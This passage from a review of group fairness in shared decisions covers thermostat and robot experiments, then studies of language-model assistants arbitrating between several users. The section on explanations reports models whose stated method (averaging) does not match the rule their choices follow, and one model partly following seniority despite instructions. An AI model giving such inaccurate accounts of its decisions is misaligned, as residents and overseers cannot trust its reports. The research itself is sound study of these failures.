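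The formula predicted the top score of 7 for the fair algorithm, but the six participants gave it 3.33 on average, only slightly more than the 2.67 they gave the efficient one. Their teams also decorated fewer cookies under the fair algorithm, 19.2 compared with 24.6 under the efficient one. Part of the problem was that equalising the use of people's abilities kept the more skilled worker away from the task they did best. An earlier study had found that a similar measure matched people's views, but those participants were judging as outside observers, much like the people who rated restaurants for fictional friends.

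Chang and colleagues then tried a measure based on equity theory, which compares what each person gets out of the work with what they put in. Getting to do a preferred task counted as the reward, and ability counted as the contribution. The new algorithm gave efficiency a weight of 0.7 and this measure 0.3. Seven new participants rated its overall fairness at 5.00, almost the same as the efficient algorithm's 4.86, but thought it took much better account of preferences, at 5.14 against 3.71. Of the four who said which robot they would rather work with next time, two chose each.

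The efficient algorithm's score rose from 2.67 in the first study to 4.86 in the second, although its objective hadn't changed. This increase was far larger than the difference between algorithms in either study. In the second study, Chang and colleagues told participants what each robot took into account and used a different kind of team. Either change could explain the increase, and so could chance, because there were so few participants. Both studies also tested the efficient algorithm first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison between algorithms.

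Equity theory is hard to apply to a thermostat because it isn't obvious what counts as a contribution. One resident might claim more influence because they pay most of the heating bill, while another who is ill could reasonably claim it because of need.

### Unequal totals, losing runs and having a say

These experiments suggest that people mind being shut out more than they mind modest inequality. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a program divided playing time between strong and weak players. When weak players got at most 25% of the time, they thought the split was unfair, but strong players thought it was fair. At 33%, both groups thought it was fair, even though the shares weren't equal. This supports setting a minimum for each person instead of minimizing a measure of inequality. A designer would need to ask the people with the smallest share where to set that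 minimum, because those doing well may not notice when it is too low.

The evidence on losing runs is less clear, because the one-sided minute in the Space Invaders games created both a losing run and an unequal total. An experiment could separate the two by giving one player the same amount of extra help either all at once or in short bursts. If people rated the short bursts as fairer, a limit on losing runs, like the one Perpetual Reset provides, would be worth having even when the totals stay unequal.

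None of these experiments varied whether people had a say in the decision. Participants couldn't vote on the restaurant rule, argue with Nao or turn down a tray of cookies. The office voting trials suggest that control can matter, so low fairness ratings might partly reflect a lack of it. Designers who optimise satisfaction rates treat people who chose to give way the same as people the system overruled.

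### From the laboratory to homes and classrooms

People who live together differ from these participants in ways that could change the results, such as having unequal power. Masthoff mentions research showing that the oldest male present most often operates the television remote control. To see whether status affected people's choices, Masthoff told about half of the 39 students that Adam was an 81-year-old grandfather. This made no significant difference, though one student said they had partly ignored Adam's ratings because of his age. But a brief written description is a weak test of how status affects decisions in a real household.

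Family members may also care whether the others are happy. Only three of the 22 staff said they had considered this when judging the clips, and one pointed out that hosts care more about their visitors' enjoyment when watching at home. In a family, a parent might be content with a cool living room as long as the baby sleeps. A fairness score based on each person's own preferred temperature would count this as a loss for the parent.

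The evidence for classrooms is even thinner. None of these experiments used pupils' own signals to set one pace, topic or activity for a whole class, or compared teaching everyone together with splitting them into faster and slower groups. The closest is a third experiment by Masthoff, in which 34 students rated how much they wanted to watch seven news items. Halfway through, some of them learned that the bulletin would open with a fire in their university building, with hundreds feared dead. When they rated the seven items again, their average rating had fallen for every item. Interest in an earthquake report dropped from 5.5 to 4.0, although Masthoff had expected it to rise.

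A lesson is unlikely to have such a dramatic effect, but it could still change what pupils want to do next. A controller that relied on preferences collected at the start of the day would not detect this change. It also could not determine whether a pupil who wants a break is tired of the subject, the headset or always having to do what someone else chose.

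## Tests of software that arbitrates between users

Assistants built on large language models take instructions in words, and several people may share one assistant. Two residents can both ask for a "comfortable" temperature and mean different things, but the assistant has to choose one setting. *PEC-Home* (2026), a simulated set of household commands for testing home assistants, includes this kind of ambiguity. A thermostat controller has a formula for choosing the setting, but a language model has none unless somebody writes one into its instructions.

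The software around these models also assumes a single user. Each message in a chat carries a role, typically "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. If three people speak, the software usually puts their words, labelled with their names, into one user message. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) points out that training also commonly reduces people's feedback to one objective instead of representing users with different aims and authority. So the system has no explicit place for how much weight each person's preferences get, although every choice between conflicting requests favours somebody.

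### Following a stated order of authority

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests 26 models in simulated workplaces. It describes the right action as the one with the largest weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about who can overrule whom and who may see what. Because the tests fix the weights and rules in advance, the scores measure how well a model follows stated priorities, not whether it would find a fair compromise without them.

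In the first task, 2 to 10 users have authority levels from 1 (an intern) to 10 (a chief executive). The model has instructions to satisfy everyone where it can and otherwise follow the person with more authority. For instance, a chief executive orders a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. In 304 scenarios, the task tests which requests the model accepts. Another 1,298 test whether it carries them out, using demands that software can check, such as a word limit.

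In the second task, the model controls access to something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. In the third, the model has to find one meeting time that suits every required participant, which makes this task the most similar to setting a shared thermostat. Another language model simulates the users in both tasks.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Serving authorised users | Meetings |
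|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

All scores are out of 100. Scores in the first column fall when a model accepts requests it should refuse or refuses requests it should accept. Stronger models have appeared since, so current assistants may well do better.

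Scores in this column also varied between versions of one company's models. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9. An update could therefore change whose requests a household's assistant follows, even if no one changed its settings.

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86 to 62. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the conflict itself, but their own control experiment supports that only in part. They gave four models one user's request at a time, taken from the same scenarios, so that nobody else was present to disagree. If conflict caused the drop, it should have disappeared:

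| Model | Drop with all users present | Drop with one user at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 points | 20.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 points | 8.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.8 points | None (a rise of 4.3) |

Most or all of the drop disappeared for the two weaker models, but most of it remained for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, probably because the requests in the conflict scenarios were just harder to carry out.

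Spelling out the rule in more detail didn't reliably help either. Adding a register of everyone's identity and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8.

### Who gets favoured

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without a rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording, roles that come up often, or whichever account dominates the conversation. If so, it would in effect give people hidden weights that change with how they phrase requests and how often they speak. Residents would then have a reason to repeat themselves and sound insistent, much as people exaggerate when a thermostat averages their requests.

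This is a conjecture, and the nearest evidence doesn't clearly support it. In the access-control task, scores stayed fairly stable whether or not unauthorised users applied pressure or claimed urgency. But access-control software has a clear rule to follow, and an assistant choosing a temperature may not. A direct test would give two people opposing requests, then swap their tones and see whether the outcome changed. It would also be worth varying who speaks first, since *When Order Matters* (2026) examines a bias towards the first speaker in debates between software agents.

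Yang and colleagues measured one hidden preference, for seniority. They gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title, and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task, not the title. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models hardly changed. So at least one model partly followed seniority despite instructions not to. In a family, the equivalent might be deferring to a parent about a teenager's own bedroom.

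The meeting task shows a more basic difficulty in keeping track of who wants what. Yang and colleagues reran it with the same calendars and constraints but had a single organiser answer for everybody, and success rose by 15 to 32 points. In one of the original conversations, Llama 3 70B announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 after a participant called Rupert had said that time was impossible. A satisfaction record based on that announcement would wrongly count Rupert as satisfied.

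Absolute success rates in this task are less certain. Using a different model to play the participants lowered them by 3 to 28 points.

### Choosing when nobody states a rule

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what models do when two people's ratings conflict and no rule says how to combine them. One of the problems had these ratings:

| Option | First person | Second person | Total | Lower rating |
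|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, but option D wins under least misery, which ranks options by their lowest rating. When asked to pick a reasonable way to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D.

The software's choice between options C and D implies a range for w, the weight given to the first person. C has a weighted total of w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 8w, and D has 4, so C wins if w is below 0.625 and D wins if it is above. If the same request produced C one day and D the next, the effect would be the same as moving w across 0.625 without telling anyone.

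Such changes were common. Du used 600 problems with random ratings and 600 with real film ratings, all chosen so that the two rules disagreed. The table gives the share of choices that matched the highest total (nearly all the rest matched least misery), and how often a model's choice changed when Du repeated an identical request on 250 of the random problems:

| Model | Random ratings | Film ratings | Choice changed on repeat |
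|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 10.0% |

The models recommended an option in 93 to 98% of cases and rarely mentioned that this involved choosing a rule. When told to choose a reasonable method, they recommended an option every time, but their recommendations still differed. Du classified the choices by rule, not by which of the two people gained, so the results don't show whether a model tends to favour the person typing.

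The instability comes from the missing rule rather than an inability to calculate, since when Du named the rule, all three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. But those trials had only two people and five options, and *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025), which tested language models on named group rules, found that performance depends on group complexity. A safer design would use the language model only to work out what each person wants, and ordinary code to combine those preferences.

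Models can also leave the choice to the user. When the user said that the model shouldn't decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, only one response in 3,600 picked an option. Almost all the others explained which option each method would produce and asked which method to use. The models hadn't stopped giving advice altogether, since they still recommended an option in 83 to 100% of cases where it was both people's favourite.

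The weakness of this approach is that whoever is typing chooses the rule. In the example, the first person would learn that D gives them a 4 and C only a 1, and could then choose least misery out of self-interest while presenting it as a matter of principle. People need to agree on the rule before they know which option it favours, or at least choose it together.

Having software facilitate a discussion doesn't guarantee that everyone takes part. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to allocate money to charities. Adding a language model to the chat had little effect on how evenly people participated. It increased the number of messages, but most of the additional messages came from the model.

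### Explanations that don't match the choice

A model's explanation does not reliably describe the rule behind its choice. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four small open models the ratings of 1,500 invented groups of four people, covering 25, 50 or 75 items. For each group, they asked for ten recommendations and an explanation that a beginner could follow. Three models' lists most closely matched those made by picking the items with the highest total ratings. The fourth model, Gemma 3, was usually closer to picking the items with the highest single rating, yet 74 to 84% of its explanations mentioned averaging.

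Llama 3.1's explanations changed with the length of the list. With 25 items, 76% of them referred to popularity without defining it, for instance by saying that the group liked these items. With 75 items, 74% mentioned averaging, and about as many mentioned similarity between people or items, which nobody had asked the model to consider. Yet its lists became less like those of the highest-total rule as the number of items grew. Residents therefore can't rely on an assistant's statement that it "averaged everyone's preferences".

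### Weighing reasons instead of requests

An alternative is to include users' reasons in the calculation. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for a robot that tests older adults for frailty. If a balance test goes wrong, the caregiver and the patient may disagree about whether to repeat it.

Each person marks each option as positive, negative or indifferent. Three situations involve no conflict:

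- everyone has the same preferences;
- some people want one option, and the rest neither object to it nor want a different one;
- nobody wants any option in particular, but everyone is indifferent to at least one.

A conflict exists if one person wants what another rejects, if two people want different things, or if they reject different things.

These definitions overlap when there are more than two options. Suppose one pupil rejects a break, another rejects virtual reality headsets, and both are indifferent to an ordinary lesson. The third situation on the list applies, so the class should get the ordinary lesson. But the pupils reject different options, which counts as a conflict, and the published algorithm checks for conflicts first. It would therefore choose the option with the strongest arguments, even if one pupil had rejected it. The frailty example has only two options, so it doesn't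 have this problem.

To resolve a conflict, the robot arranges the reasons in a network in which each argument can support or attack an option or another argument. Every argument and option starts with a base score b from 0 to 1. The robot adds up the strengths of an option's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get E, then calculates the option's own strength:

strength = b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

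strength = b − b × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

The option with the greatest strength wins. In Civit and colleagues' example, all base scores are 0.5. The caregiver has two arguments for repeating the test: the robot sometimes measures inaccurately, and patients deserve a second chance. The patient's one argument against repeating it is being short of time.

For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. For not repeating, E is −0.5 and the strength is 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat tests that go wrong. The patient then loses balance, which supports a new argument, the risk of falling, and raises that argument's strength to 0.6. E for repeating drops to 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strengths become 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot stops repeating tests.

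The caregiver was ahead at first only because the caregiver had two arguments and the patient had one. If the patient adds that they have another appointment soon, and this counts as a separate argument against repeating, the two sides tie at 0.5. But in Civit and colleagues' network, the appointment only supports the argument about being short of time, and repeating still wins by 0.57 to 0.43. The network's designer therefore has a lot of influence over who wins. Direct links also had more effect when Civit and colleagues switched on every argument in one scenario. Each direct link to an option changed that option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while each indirect link changed it by about 0.01 or less.

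People also have a reason to exaggerate by calling their own arguments extremely important, because when two people have one argument each, the argument with the higher base score wins. Civit and colleagues mention a safety layer against manipulation as future work. They also warn that giving caregivers' medical arguments higher scores could make the system systematically override patients.

They evaluated the method by calculating the outcome for every combination of arguments, with all base scores at 0.5:

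| Scenario | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient wants to repeat, caregiver doesn't | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| The same, without arguments about falling | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Caregiver wants to repeat, patient doesn't | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
| The same, without arguments about falling | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The network mainly favours the more cautious option, whichever person wants it. But these percentages don't predict what would happen in a clinic, because they weight every combination equally. The risk of falling is active in about 94% of the combinations, but presumably in a far smaller share of real tests.

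The conflict here is between people, and the arguments came from design sessions with health professionals and patients. But no caregiver and patient used the method to settle a dispute. The method is consistent, since the same arguments and scores always give the same strengths, and anyone can trace the calculation. The robot doesn't yet explain that calculation, and it still needs another rule, or an answer from the users, to break a tie.

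### Fixed priorities

A priority order is easier to explain than a network of arguments. Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, use one in a smart home run by ten software agents, most of them based on language models. If the climate agent wants to turn the heating up and the energy agent wants to turn it down, the system goes through four steps:

1. If one of the commands comes from the safety agent, it wins.
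2. Otherwise, a language model chooses, using the sensor readings, the residents' settings and the agents' priorities.
3. If the language model fails to answer, the agent with the better score for past performance wins.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the higher fixed priority wins.

The priorities range from 1.0 for safety to 0.4 for maintenance, with health at 0.9 and energy at 0.6. Residents can adjust some of them. Moving a slider from energy saving towards comfort lowers the energy agent's priority to 0.5 and raises the climate agent's to 0.6. Nobody can change the nine locked settings, which include the safety thresholds.

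Putting smoke alarms above comfort is hard to object to, but if people were ranked the same way, whoever was at the bottom would lose every dispute. Yang and colleagues say that they are not recommending the authority levels in their tests, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decision.

The past-performance score would cause a different problem if a designer applied it to residents. It is

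0.6 × acceptance rate × (1 − 0.5 × conflict rate) + 0.4 × priority

Suppose two residents each have a priority of 0.5 and the system has accepted all their commands. One conflicts with others 20% of the time and scores 0.74, while the other conflicts 80% of the time and scores 0.56. A person with unusual preferences, who conflicts with others more often, would therefore lose more often. FAIRO and voting rules with a memory are designed to do the opposite, by favoring people who have lost in the past.

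Rangila and colleagues tested only conflicts between software agents, in one simulated household with 16 devices. They report that the system resolved every conflict and always preserved safety decisions, but they don't report how many conflicts each step resolved. The second step is the main concern because models often changed their choices in Du's tests. The system logs the reason for each decision in a record that is hard to alter, but the logged reason may still be inaccurate.

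The software's own checks also accepted all 3,916 agent decisions in ten repeated sessions, but they did not test whether residents would have agreed. Two residents who want different slider positions would still need a way to settle their disagreement, and Rangila and colleagues leave a version for residents who share a home to future work.

### Asking a person to approve

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) leaves the final decision to a person. Its system looks for automation rules that make sense individually but interfere with each other. For example, a robot vacuum sets off a motion sensor, a second rule marks somebody as home because of the movement, and a third unlocks the front door.

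SHACR stores the home's devices, rules and physical effects as a network, which a language model searches for conflicts. It explains each conflict and proposes a repair, such as an extra condition on a rule. It can't delete rules or devices, and it can't change anything until a user approves. Afterwards it checks whether the conflict is gone and, if not, proposes another.

Marghalani and colleagues describe that check as a search for contradictory commands to the same device. Neither the vacuum nor the door lock ever receives contradictory commands, so the check might report success even if the repair had failed.

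Marghalani and colleagues tested detection on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, 88 of which were in conflict. SHACR found 70 of the 88 conflicting rules and wrongly flagged 20 others. The same language model without the network found 42. With seven worked examples in its instructions, SHACR found 79 and wrongly flagged none. However, some of those examples targeted mistakes it had made on this test set, and the researchers call the perfect precision "likely optimistic".

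No users tested SHACR's repairs or approval step, and the conflicts studied were between rules, not people. Conflicting rules can still reflect a disagreement between people. For example, a rule that cools a room and a rule that turns off the air conditioning to save energy may belong to two residents who disagree about money. SHACR would then show a repair to whoever opened the dashboard, and that person's approval would decide the outcome for both residents.

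Requiring everyone's approval would protect the other resident, but it favors whoever likes the current setting. Suppose that in the house where residents want 62, 67 and 77°F, each resident vetoes any change that would take the temperature more than 2.5 degrees from their preference. If the thermostat starts at 62°F, the sleeper will block anything above 64.5°F. If it starts at 77°F, the person relaxing will block anything below 74.5°F. The final temperature for the same three people can therefore differ by at least 10 degrees depending on where the thermostat started.

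Approval also takes time. A thermostat that updates its setting every six minutes would need 240 approvals a day from each resident, so in practice people can approve a rule or a change to one, but not every action that follows.
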